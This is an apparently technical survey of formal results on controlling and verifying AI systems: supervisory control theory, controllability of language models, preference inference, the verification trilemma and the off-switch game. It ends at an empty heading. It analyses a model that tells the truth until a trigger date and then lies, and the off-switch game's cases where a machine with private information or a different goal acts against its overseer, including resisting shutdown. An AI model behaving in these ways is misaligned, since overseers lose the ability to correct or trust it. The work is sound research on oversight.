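Many systems, including computer operating systems, change through separate events rather than continuous motion. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham survey the theory they founded for such systems. In this theory, a supervisor watches the events and can block some of them but not others. The system itself determines which of the unblocked events happens, as Reniers and Cai explain in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024).

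Suppose an AI agent on a company's network can read files, connect to the internet and, once connected, send data out. The supervisor can block reading and connecting but not sending. The requirement is a set K of allowed sequences of events, in this case all sequences in which the agent sends nothing. Ramadge and Wonham's condition is

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄,

where K̄ contains the allowed sequences and all their beginnings, Σᵤ contains the events that nobody can block, and L(G) contains every sequence the system can produce. In words, if an unblockable event can happen after an allowed sequence, the result must also be allowed. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) puts it intuitively: nothing can "push" the system outside K.

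If K is non-empty and includes the beginnings of all its sequences, a supervisor that permits exactly K exists if and only if the condition holds. The condition fails for the agent because connecting is allowed and the agent may then send data, so no supervisor can permit exactly K. According to *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2017), the usual remedy is to enforce the largest part of K that meets the condition. Here that means blocking the connection, so the agent can still read files but nothing leaves the network.

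For a system with finitely many states, a program can compute this remedy by working backwards. It marks every state in which a violation has occurred, then marks every state from which an unblockable event leads to a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no more. The supervisor then blocks every event that leads into a marked state. If the starting state is marked, no supervisor can enforce the requirement.

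Changing the supervisor's powers or information changes the answer. Reniers and Cai let the supervisor force certain events to happen before an unblockable one can. If it could force the agent to disconnect before sending, it could safely permit some connections. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that K must also be "observable" when the supervisor misses some events. Roughly, the supervisor must never have to permit an event after one history and block it after another that looks the same to it. *Reactive Supervisory Control of Open Discrete-event Systems* (2018) adds that an input from the environment can force an undesired output. This problem is familiar in AI systems that take instructions from strangers.

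In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, "controllable" and "observable" describe a requirement, whereas in Kalman's they describe a system, so a paper that borrows either word has to specify which definition it uses. Ramadge and Wonham's theory is closer to most claims about AI control because it specifies what the controller may block, what it can observe and what must never happen. But it also needs a list of every sequence the system can produce. Nobody can write one for the inside of a large language model, but engineers can often write one for the software through which an agent acts.

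### Measuring how far a model can be steered

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies reachability and controllability to models that generate text and images. It treats a conversation as a control system that starts from an opening text, takes the user's messages as inputs, and outputs a measurement of the model's reply, such as its length or a formality score. A value is reachable from an opening if some sequence of messages produces it. The model is controllable on a set of values if every value in the set is reachable from every opening.

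The paper's formula requires the reachable values to be exactly the target set, which would forbid the model from reaching anything else. Its explanation and algorithm require only that the model can reach everything in the target set, so the paper uses that definition in practice.

Nobody can try every message, so they sample. They divide the possible values into N bins and ignore any bin that the sampled messages hit with probability below *p*. The chance that *m* samples all miss a particular remaining bin is at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ, so the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − *p*)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, it is enough to take

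m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

With ten bins and both *p* and δ at 5 percent, that comes to 104 samples. In a check on the language model Gemma3-4B, about 40 would have been enough.

To estimate controllability, Cheng and colleagues repeat the procedure from *k* random openings and keep only the values the model reached from all of them. They count a value as controllable if the model can reach it from at least 90 percent of openings, and their settings require at least 57 openings. All these estimates have to be right at once, which raises the number of samples per opening to more than 180 for ten bins.

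The guarantee for this second step fails in borderline cases. Suppose the sampled messages produce some value 6 percent of the time from half the openings and 4 percent of the time from the rest. With *p* at 5 percent, only half the openings count as reaching the value, so it is not controllable. But 180 samples from each opening will almost certainly produce it every time, and the procedure will report it as controllable. The mistake is mild, since the value did occur from each opening tested. The reasoning does work for a deterministic model if "reachable" means only that some message produces the value. In that case, a value reachable from fewer than 90 percent of openings has less than a 0.25 percent chance of being reachable from all 57 sampled openings.

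The experiments in the main text used three small open models. The table shows the results after five turns, with five examples in the first message and feedback after each reply.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | not fully controllable | fully controllable | fully controllable |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18 percent of the range | 7 percent | 61 percent |
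| Text length from 1 to 10 characters | below 80 percent | below 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Even or odd number | not fully controllable | fully controllable | not fully controllable |

Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable on formality. Across versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality range grew with size. But even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random replies would miss by 0.33. With examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09. In one conversation the user asked for 25.65 percent formality. The model's first sentence scored 12.27 percent, and after one correction it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24 percent.

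Image models did worse. When users asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. For colour saturation, the main text of *GenCtrl* describes the models as not controllable, while the appendix describes FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, as "theoretically controllable". Both covered the whole saturation range, but the correlation between the requested and actual levels was below 0.1. So some request produces each level, as the formal definition requires, but it is rarely the request for that level. A user of a deterministic model could still record which request gives which result.

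### Four nested levels

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, extend the approach to the inside of the model. They describe it as four processes, each running inside the next:

- Token: within one layer of the network, information passes between tokens, the short pieces into which the model divides text.
- Depth: activations, the numbers that represent the text, pass from one layer to the next.
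- Generation: the model runs through all its layers to add a token, then repeats this until the reply is complete.
- Interaction: the reply affects a user or some software, and the response becomes part of the model's next input.

The level determines what a controller can measure and change. At the depth level, it can measure and change the activations directly. One method trains a linear sensor, ζ = Wᵀh + b, to estimate a feature such as negativity from the activations *h*. When the reading exceeds a limit, the controller adds to *h* the smallest correction that brings the reading back to the limit, (ζₘₐₓ − ζ)W/‖W‖². For example, if W = (3,4), b = 0 and *h* = (2,1), the reading is 10. With a limit of 5, the correction is (−0.6, −0.8), which brings the reading to 5. The method guarantees only that the reading stays within the limit, so any negativity the sensor misses goes uncorrected.

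At the interaction level, the controller can only send messages and read replies, as a person supervising an agent does. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider this the hardest level to govern and want it to be the last line of defence.

Amo Alonso and Pavone call their framework "far from being a finished theory" and identify several gaps. Researchers design and test controllers for each of the four levels separately, although a correction at one level changes the conditions at the others, and nobody has yet combined all four. Designers add control to finished models instead of building models to be controlled. The classical tools were not designed for systems with billions of parameters, and the existing guarantees cover one feature, layer or level at a time.

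They are less careful when they suggest that regulators could use such guarantees as certificates that hold "independent of any particular prompt distribution". But Cheng and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the chosen distributions of messages and openings. Their method works without knowing those distributions, but its results still depend on them.

### Steering a system and keeping it safe

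A model that can write at any level of formality may still give instructions for making a poison, in formal or informal language. Measuring harm instead of formality does not solve the problem. If a model is controllable over the whole range from harmless to deadly, then from any opening, some user can get the deadliest reply. The two properties have different quantifiers:

- Controllable: for every start and every outcome of interest, some inputs produce that outcome.
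- Safe whatever users do: for every start and all inputs, the outcome is harmless.

If the outcomes of interest include a harmful one, no system can be both perfectly controllable and safe, because anyone can steer a perfectly controllable system to any of those outcomes.

Sampling is also better suited to the first property, for the same reason that tests can prove that a program is unsafe but not that it is safe. In the *GenCtrl* experiments, *p* was 5 percent, so the guarantee does not cover an attack that works with one sampled message in a thousand.

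Ashby's account of regulation suggests a better definition of control, because it separates the person who sets the target from the disturbances. A perfect regulator lets that person determine the outcome and keeps the disturbances from affecting it. For an AI system, this means the operator's instructions would have to work whatever other users type, which is a stronger condition than controllability. Meeting this condition would still not make the system safe if the operator chose a harmful target.

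Safety also usually means staying within limits, whereas controllability means being able to reach any chosen state. Suppose the cart's track runs from position 0 to 10. The cart with an engine passes Kalman's test, but at position 9 with velocity 5 it will reach 14 at the next step, whatever the engine does. The cart whose position the controller can shift directly fails the test, yet from the same state an input of −5 at every step keeps it at 9. Passing the test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the cart on its track.

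Control theory also has a definition for this. A set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in the set, some input keeps the next state in the set. For the cart with an engine, one such set contains the states in which both the position and the position plus the velocity lie between 0 and 10. If the cart starts in this set, a controller that measures the state can keep it on the track forever. To prove this, we need to know where each input leads from each state. The cart's equation gives us this information, but for a model trained on data we usually have only a sample of its behaviour.

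## What changes when the system is learned from data or has goals of its own?

Proofs about arbitrary programs usually give the controller the complete code and assume that the program does not react to the controller. Neither assumption fits modern AI well. A trained model consists mostly of billions of numbers that people can only partly interpret, so they learn what it does largely by running it a finite number of times. A system that pursues a goal may, if it serves that goal, behave differently when it detects a test or stop people from switching it off.

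### One behaviour, several preferences

To make an AI do what people want, a controller has to find out what they want. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches people act and infers their reward function, a rule that assigns a value to every action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine the reward function.

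They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The machine sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(R). Suppose Anna can have cake or salad for lunch and always takes cake. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of cake | Value of salad | Anna's planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | picks the option with the higher value |
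| 0 | 1 | picks the option with the lower value |
| 0 | 0 | picks cake whatever the values are |

Someone who wants to eat salad but gives in to temptation every day behaves like a planner that picks the worse option. A planner that ignores values fits any reward function, which proves the theorem that for every behaviour and every reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Watching Anna for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the machine has complete data on what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help by itself either, since her answer is one more piece of behaviour to explain.

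The machine loses a full point if it orders cake for Anna but she values salad. If it flips a coin instead, it loses half a point on average whichever she values. In general, no way of acting can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to compute Anna's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. But "she values whatever she does, and does what she values" adds only a few instructions to that description, so it is among the simplest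 explanations. Reversing an explanation adds only one minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

This reasoning requires a programming language in which such small operations are short, because somebody could design a language that encodes the true explanation as a single 0. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex than the simplest ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this claim but do not prove it, and they call it a conjecture.

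They propose giving the machine "normative assumptions" about people, which observation cannot supply. If the machine assumes that people who give in to temptation tend to regret it and say so, it can treat Anna's complaints after lunch as evidence that she values salad. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. The theorem therefore rules out learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not learning them with extra assumptions. It doesn't apply to requirements that don't mention preferences, such as never deleting a file.

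### Two goals that pass the same tests

The same ambiguity arises when people try to infer a machine's goal from its behavior. If they knew what the machine would do in every situation, they could predict any harm without knowing its goal. But they have seen a trained model act in only some situations.

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) builds an impossibility claim on this gap in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. That date has passed, but the argument also works with a later one. Both rules produce the same answers until the chosen moment, so testing the answers before then cannot show which rule the model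 learned. Arvan concludes that nobody can find out whether a model will misbehave until it is too late, and that safety testing provides at best an illusion of safety.

The example shows that testing cannot give certainty, but it doesn't show that testing gives no evidence. Suppose we start with three possibilities and then see the model give 1,000 truthful answers:

| Possibility | Probability before testing | Probability after testing |
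|---|---|---|
| always truthful | 50 percent | 83 percent |
| lies at random in 1 percent of answers | 40 percent | below 0.01 percent |
| lies only after a future date | 10 percent | 17 percent |

The tests have almost ruled out the random liar and made it much more likely that the model is truthful. But the truthful model is still only five times as likely as the delayed liar, just as it was before the tests. More tests of the same kind will not change that ratio, so the result depends heavily on how likely the delayed liar was before testing.

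Arvan notes that infinitely many misaligned goals fit any set of tests, but that doesn't make such goals likely, because infinitely many possibilities can share a small total probability. For example, 5 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on never add up to more than 10 percent. To estimate the probability, we need to know what kinds of goals training tends to produce. Evidence from inside the model can also help. Arvan dismisses it because researchers can examine only a tiny subset of situations, but a fact about a system's structure can cover situations that nobody has tested, as the invariant did for the program that adds even numbers. Nobody has found such a proof of truthfulness for a large language model, though Arvan's example doesn't rule one out.

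Arvan proposes treating AI as societies treat people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But his argument applies to people too, since any honest citizen might be following a rule to stay honest only until next year. Societies cope because they accept less than certainty. If less than certainty is also acceptable for AI, the standard of success is lower than the one in his proof.

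### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, states the problem of testing more exactly. A verifier is a procedure that receives a model and returns "aligned" or "unaligned". Each model has an alignment score between 0 and 1, and it counts as aligned if the score is at least 1 − δ for a chosen tolerance δ. A verifier can have three good properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned model.
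- Completeness: it certifies every aligned model.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

Agarwal claims that no verifier can have all three, and gives two separate arguments for this.

The "semantic barrier" is a computational result about networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Finding an input that makes such a network break a simple linear condition is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method always succeeds unless P = NP. For architectures that can run any program, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem to show that the question is undecidable. She accepts that only the NP-complete version applies to deployed language models, because their context windows are fixed and their precision is finite. Her theorem is also too broad. It covers every non-trivial alignment property, including some that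 a single run can check, such as "outputs a positive number on input 0".

The "statistical barrier" comes from the verifier's limited information. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two models that give the same answers on all of them, though only one is aligned. A tractable verifier has time to try only finitely many inputs, so it must return the same verdict on some such pair. If it is sound, it rejects both models, and it is incomplete because one of them is aligned.

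This argument assumes the verifier can only run the model, but Agarwal's definition gives it the model itself. The difference matters even in her own illustration, where each model has a single parameter θ and outputs 1 on inputs above θ and 0 on the rest. Inputs range from 0 to 1, and the model is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and fast. Even a verifier that can only run the model needs to test just one input, 0.05. An output of 1 means θ is below 0.05, so the model is aligned. The verifier rejects the model if the output is 0, which is a mistake only when θ is exactly 0.05.

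Agarwal also proves that a sound verifier with *n* test inputs must reject aligned models across an interval of length at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)). But in the proof, the verifier chooses its test inputs first, and the boundary between aligned and misaligned models is then placed in a gap between them. The proof therefore shows only that every set of inputs misses some boundary, which may differ from set to set. A verifier that knows the requirement can test at the boundary.

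The statistical barrier is still an obstacle for someone who can't look inside the model, such as a customer who reaches it over the internet, but it doesn't automatically apply to a developer who has the parameters. If P equalled NP, that developer could quickly check a linear condition on a ReLU network by reasoning about its parameters instead of trying the inputs one at a time. The two barriers are therefore less independent than Agarwal claims when she argues that the statistical one would remain even if P equalled NP.

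Agarwal then sets out what is achievable if a verifier gives up one of the three properties:

| Property given up | Guarantee that remains | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | always right, but sometimes far too slow | solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou, on small or moderate networks |
| Completeness | no false certificates, over a limited region of inputs | bound propagation |
| Soundness | a quick verdict, with some chance of certifying a misaligned model | benchmarks, attacks by testers, reward scores |

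To illustrate bound propagation, she trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square of safe inputs. Her verifier passes a range of inputs through the network and calculates a range that must contain every output. It certified regions covering up to 49 percent of the square. For regions covering 64 percent or more, the calculated minimum was below 0.5, so the verifier gave no certificate. For the whole square, the calculated minimum was 0.0002. These figures reflect the method's limits more than the network's behavior, because the calculated range is often wider than the true one. For example, if *x* lies between 0 and 1, this arithmetic gives *x* − *x* a range of −1 to 1, although its value is always 0.

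Statistical tests can make the chance of a false certificate small, but they usually measure a substitute for alignment, such as a reward score, so the guarantee covers the substitute. Agarwal wants anyone who makes a safety claim to state which property they gave up, which inputs and requirement the guarantee covers, and what it leaves out.

Agarwal calls her result the "Alignment Verification Trilemma". *Position*, by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, uses "Alignment Trilemma" for a conflict between three goals when training models on human ratings: representing diverse values, keeping training tractable and withstanding attacks. Both trilemmas include tractability, but Agarwal's is about checking a finished model and theirs is about producing one, so neither implies the other.

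### Does a useful network have to fail?

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, makes a much stronger claim than Agarwal. A universal approximator is a family of networks that can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function. Yao's central theorem is that catastrophic failures are inevitable in any universal approximator that performs usefully on real tasks. A second theorem concerns the share of inputs at which a network is "(ε, δ)-safe". It puts this share at no more than

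K · exp(−αC/δᵈ),

where C is the size of the network, *d* is the number of input dimensions, and K and α are constants. For a large network the bound is practically zero.

Yao never defines "(ε, δ)-safe", but he describes the opposite, catastrophic behaviour, as a dramatic change in output after a tiny change in input. The natural reading is that a network is safe at *x* if moving *x* by at most δ changes the output by at most ε. On this reading the bound is false. It doesn't contain ε, yet if every output lies between 0 and 1 and ε is 1, no change can exceed ε, so every input is safe however large the network is. The bound also falls as δ falls, which would mean that smaller disturbances leave fewer inputs safe. In another of Yao's formulas, for ReLU networks, δ has the opposite effect.

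One problem is that Yao counts creases in a network's output as catastrophes. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, where the slope changes but the output does not jump. The function max(0, *x*) has a crease at 0, yet moving *x* by δ never changes its value by more than δ. Yao calculates from his formulas that the largest safe network for one set of tolerances has a size of about 0.000028, so even a single neuron would be far over the limit.

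The proof of the central theorem has three main steps, and none of them holds:

1. Almost every smooth function is dense with catastrophes. Yao cites a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney, who showed that a typical smooth map from a plane to a plane has only folds, which lie along curves, and cusps, which are isolated points. Such typical maps are dense among all maps, but their folds are not dense in the plane.
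2. Real tasks require catastrophic functions. Yao's evidence is adversarial examples, inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a model give a wrong answer. But a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after such a change. The correct answer stays the same, so the instability is in the model and not in the task.
3. A universal approximator can approximate catastrophic functions, so it has catastrophes. For every function the family contains a network close to it, but a trained network computes only one function. By the same reasoning, every book would contain libel, because the alphabet can spell it.

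Yao derives corollaries from this theorem against whole research programmes, including constitutional AI (training a model on written principles), debate between AI systems, interpretability, automated verification and the use of AI in alignment research. Nearly all the corollaries rest on the same argument, that the method fails because it needs a universal approximator, which has catastrophes.

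The corollaries would not follow even if the central theorem were true. Agarwal's bound propagation verifies a network with simple arithmetic and contains no network. A system that sometimes fails can still find a correct safety proof, which a small and reliable program can then check. Yao also infers that a tool for interpreting networks must be uninterpretable because it has catastrophes, but the rule "answer yes if *x* is above 0" changes its answer abruptly and anyone can understand it. According to his corollary on self-modification, the density of catastrophes at least doubles. This is impossible for large networks, whose density he puts close to 1, because a density cannot exceed 1.

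Yao answers the objection that neural networks work well in practice by arguing that real data occupy a small part of the input space, so a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe, but an attacker can easily find one that does. This explains adversarial examples reasonably well and is a good reason to worry about attackers. But it also makes safety depend on which inputs a system receives, so a controller that restricts the inputs might avoid the failures.

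### When a machine leaves its off switch alone

Agarwal and Yao treat the controlled system as an object to examine. The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats it as a player. A machine is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The machine wants whatever the person wants, but it is unsure whether U is positive or negative. It has three options:

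- act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over the machine's uncertainty;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the person knows U, allows the action if U is positive and otherwise switches the machine off. Then the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], which is at least as high as the value of acting immediately, E[U], or of switching off, 0. Waiting is strictly better than both if the machine assigns positive probability to both U > 0 and U < 0. For example, if U is 10 with probability 60 percent and −10 with probability 40 percent, acting has an expected value of 2 and waiting has an expected value of 6.

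The result depends on the machine's uncertainty about U. If it is certain that U is 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and acting becomes better if waiting reduces that value even slightly.

Whether the machine waits also depends on the probability *q* that the person makes the wrong choice. In the example, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q*, which is less than the value of acting once *q* exceeds 40 percent. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the machine would otherwise act, it waits only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A machine that is 95 percent sure that acting is right leaves the switch alone only if the person errs less than 5 percent of the time.

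Private information can reverse the result even if the person reasons perfectly. The person may have good grounds to expect harm and would always switch the machine off, while the machine has a record that raises the chance of benefit to 90 percent. Acting is then worth 8 and waiting is worth 0, so the machine acts against the person's wishes even though its goal is to serve the person's interests.

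Finally, the machine may have a different goal. If it assigns the action a value of 10 regardless of U, and expects the person to switch it off half the time, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 10. A proof that goal-directed machines resist shutdown, or that they accept it, therefore needs assumptions about the machine's goal, its uncertainty, and what the person knows and does.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too. The machine has to treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that its action is harmful. If it assumed that people do the opposite of what they want, it would treat reaching for the switch as encouragement.

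### Alignment as agreement

The off-switch game has one person, one machine and one action. Nayebi proposed a far more general model in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and revised it in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). He observed that no unified framework covered alignment under minimal assumptions, and set out to supply one.

The model has M tasks and N agents, some human and some artificial. Each task *j* has a finite number of possible states, and an objective *f*ⱼ that gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and different partial information about the true state. They exchange messages and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They succeed if, for every task *j* and every pair of agents *i* and *k*,

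Pr(|Eᵢ[*f*ⱼ] − Eₖ[*f*ⱼ]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

The agents' estimates of the objective's value differ by at most ε, except with a probability below δ. For example, if the task is to rate how harmful a reply is and ε is 0.05, agents who estimate 0.60 and 0.64 agree.

As a seven-part statement, Nayebi's general lower bound looks like this:

| Part | In the general lower bound |
|---|---|
| Systems | N agents who reason perfectly |
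| Powers | exchange messages |
| Information | each agent's own beliefs and partial view of the state |
| Requirement | estimates within ε of each other on every task |
| Standard of success | probability above 1 − δ |
| Resources | a limited number of bits, with unlimited computing power |
| Order of quantifiers | for some tasks and starting beliefs, every protocol needs many bits |

The number of bits grows at least in proportion to MN² log(1/ε), where M is the number of tasks and N is the number of agents. Nayebi proves stronger bounds for narrower classes of protocol. In one class, each bit can shift probabilities only by a limited factor, and the agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs. The bound for this class is MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), where D is the smallest number of states in any task and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start.

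Agents can still reach agreement using a protocol from Nayebi, within a number of messages proportional to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²), where D is now the largest number of states. Agents with limited computing power may take vastly longer. In one example with two agents and one task, his formula gives far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. But that figure is an upper limit for one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement must take that long. He also shows that when protocols learn by sampling, some pairs of agents whose beliefs differ by ν need at least on the order of 1/ν samples. If they disagree only about a one-in-a-million event, that means about a million samples.

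Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and that reward hacking, in which a system scores well by means its designers did not intend, is inevitable in large state spaces. His bounds support weaker claims. A bound proportional to M is prohibitive only if the number of separate values is itself enormous, for instance one for each of exponentially many states. The bounds also describe the worst case, and people's values may overlap enough that agreeing on one makes the next easier. The sampling bound shows that agents will overlook rare states, but reward hacking also requires a system to find and exploit those states. Nayebi's practical advice is still sensible. He recommends agreeing on a small number of objectives and concentrating oversight on the states where mistakes would be dangerous.

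The 2025 version presents two earlier proposals as special cases. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows, and the machine learns it from what the person does. The 2026 version compares these and other approaches on ten features, such as whether they handle several tasks or tolerate noisy messages. Nayebi credits his own framework with all ten, debate with five and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with four.

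One framework can have more features than another without containing it. To show that debate is a special case of Nayebi's agreement model, we would need a way to turn every debate into an agreement problem that succeeds exactly when the debate does. A debate succeeds if the judge reaches the right answer, whereas Nayebi's agents only have to reach the same answer. Agents who start with the same false belief and the same information agree without sending a message. Debaters also try to win, while Nayebi's agents gain nothing by misleading each other. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the machine then acts on what it has learned, but the agreement model stops before anyone acts.

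For control, the model's most important omission is actions. An AI and its operator may meet the model's requirement by agreeing that deleting a database has a value of 0.02, and the AI may then delete it. Nayebi points out that an objective can also represent which action is best, but agreeing on the best action doesn't make the AI take it. The model also can't represent an off switch, a sandbox or a filter, because agents can only send messages. It can't express the halting-problem results either, because each task has finitely many states and no agent is a program that might run forever.

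Nayebi argues that if alignment is hard for ideal agents who exchange honest messages, it can only be harder for real ones. That is reasonable if the aim is agreement. But control may require much less, because a person can unplug a machine without agreeing with it, so a lower bound on what agreement requires does not carry over to control. Nayebi addresses shutdown in separate work on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, where he looks for a small set of values that would guarantee it.

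## How can two impossibility results be compared?

Nayebi's lower bound on agreement does not carry over to unplugging a machine, but some impossibility results do carry over to others. If no controller can succeed even with the source code, then none can succeed without it, because a controller that has the code can ignore it. The general form of such a result is:

No controller in C achieves success S on every system in X.

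Here C is a set of controllers, X is a set of systems, and S is a standard of success for some requirement. The result is stronger when C is larger, X is smaller or S is easier:

1. Suppose somebody has proved the result for C, X and S.
2. Take a second claim with the same requirement, but with fewer controllers C′, more systems X′ and a harder standard S′.
3. If a controller in C′ achieved S′ on every system in X′, it would also belong to C and achieve S on every system in X.
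4. No such controller exists, so the second claim is true as well.

The controller's powers, information and resources together determine C. Increasing any of them makes C larger, as long as the controller can leave the extra unused and the system does not react to it. The order of quantifiers also affects how strong a result is. Usually, every controller fails on some system, which may differ between controllers. A result is stronger if every controller fails on the same system.

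We cannot rank two results this way if their differences point in opposite directions. Three statements are true of the two-state system:

- No blind controller can guarantee success more than half the time.
- No blind controller can guarantee success every time.
- No controller with a finite number of readings from a 90 percent accurate sensor can guarantee success every time.

The statement about half the time implies that a blind controller cannot always succeed, because its standard is easier to meet. The statement about sensors also implies this, because its controllers can do more. Neither of these statements implies the other, since each is stronger in only one way. A result that combined the easier standard with the more capable controllers would imply all three statements, but it would be false, because a single reading is enough to succeed 90 percent of the time.

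Standards that look unrelated can sometimes be ranked. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* sets two conditions for a gate: its probabilities of accepting harmful changes must have a finite sum, and its probabilities of accepting beneficial ones must have an infinite sum. A gate that is always right meets both conditions, because the harmful sum is 0 and the beneficial sum grows by 1 at every step. A gate that accepts no harmful changes and half of the beneficial ones also meets both, although it is often wrong. The two conditions are therefore easier to meet than always being right, so in this respect a proof that no gate can meet them is stronger than a proof that no gate can always be right.

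The rule applies only when both results concern the same requirement, because whether a stricter requirement is harder to satisfy depends on the controller's task. A controller that makes a system meet a strict requirement also makes it meet any looser one, so if no controller can enforce the looser requirement, none can enforce the strict one. This reasoning fails when the controller's task is to judge whether a program meets the requirement. For example, "the code contains no forbidden operation" is stricter than "the program never performs one", but the strict requirement is easy to check and the looser one is undecidable.

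### Eight results side by side

The table below presents eight results as seven-part statements. They are Yampolskiy's proof about the order "Disobey!", the containment theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, Pérez-Acle's two theorems, one on safety and one on time limits, Agarwal's statistical barrier, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem on preferences, Nayebi's lower bound on agreement, and the finding by Cheng and colleagues that the model SmolLM3-3B is not fully controllable on formality.

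| Result | Systems | Powers | Information | Requirement | Standard of success | Resources | Order of quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | any AI | give any order | not stated | the AI fulfils the order | always | not stated | one order defeats every AI |
| Containment | every program with every input | allow or disable a run in advance | code and input | no harm to humans | always right | any finite amount | each controller fails on some run |
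| Safety | every program | confirm, or keep waiting | code | no forbidden operation | confirm every safe program and no other | no limit | each procedure fails on some program |
| Time limit | every program, for *T* steps | permit or forbid | code and *T* | no forbidden operation within *T* steps | always right | far fewer than *T* steps | each checker fails on some program |
| Testing | models that no finite set of tests can sort | certify or reject | answers to finitely many inputs | alignment score of at least 1 − δ | certify every aligned model and no other | time limited by a power of the model's size | each verifier fails on some model |
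| Preferences | people with any planner and any reward function | act for the person | the person's complete behaviour | serve the person's reward function | lose less than half the worst possible loss | unlimited data | each method fails for some person |
| Agreement | ideal agents | exchange messages | own beliefs and a partial view | estimates within ε of each other | probability above 1 − δ | too few bits | some tasks and beliefs defeat every protocol |
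| Formality | SmolLM3-3B | send messages | replies and their scores | produce each level from 0 to 1 | reach every level from every sampled opening | five turns | each opening and level may have its own messages |

Where a proof and the paper's official definition differ, as they do on the information in Agarwal's result, the table follows the proof.

Eight results make 28 pairs, and the rule applies to only one of them, containment and safety, because no other pair has requirements that are close enough. The time-limited requirement differs from these two because a program may perform the forbidden operation after step *T*. For the other 27 pairs, neither result can be called stronger until somebody finds a reduction between them.

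### Deciding safety and confirming it

A program that decided safety would also confirm it, because it would return "yes" for exactly the safe programs. Pérez-Acle proved that no procedure can confirm every safe program, so no program can decide which programs are safe. The reverse inference fails because halting is undecidable, yet we can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops.

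To apply this to the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, we have to match the systems and the requirement. Their controller judges a program together with an input, whereas Pérez-Acle's judges every program on the input 0. His set of systems is therefore smaller, and a controller that could judge every program on every input could also judge his. Their requirement is about harm, and his is about one forbidden operation. But Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the programming language contains an operation that harms humans. If we treat that as the forbidden operation and consider only programs that can do harm in no other way, the requirements then match, and the set of systems is smaller still.

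Every difference now makes Pérez-Acle's result the stronger one. It rules out success even for controllers that may wait forever and are held to an easier standard, and it needs fewer systems, so it implies the containment theorem.

This comparison ranks the theorems but not their proofs. Pérez-Acle credits his construction to Alfonseca and colleagues, whose program HaltHarm is safe exactly when the computation inside it never stops. No procedure can confirm, for every computation that never stops, that it never stops, so their construction also proves the stronger theorem, although they stated only the weaker one.

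### Ranking different requirements

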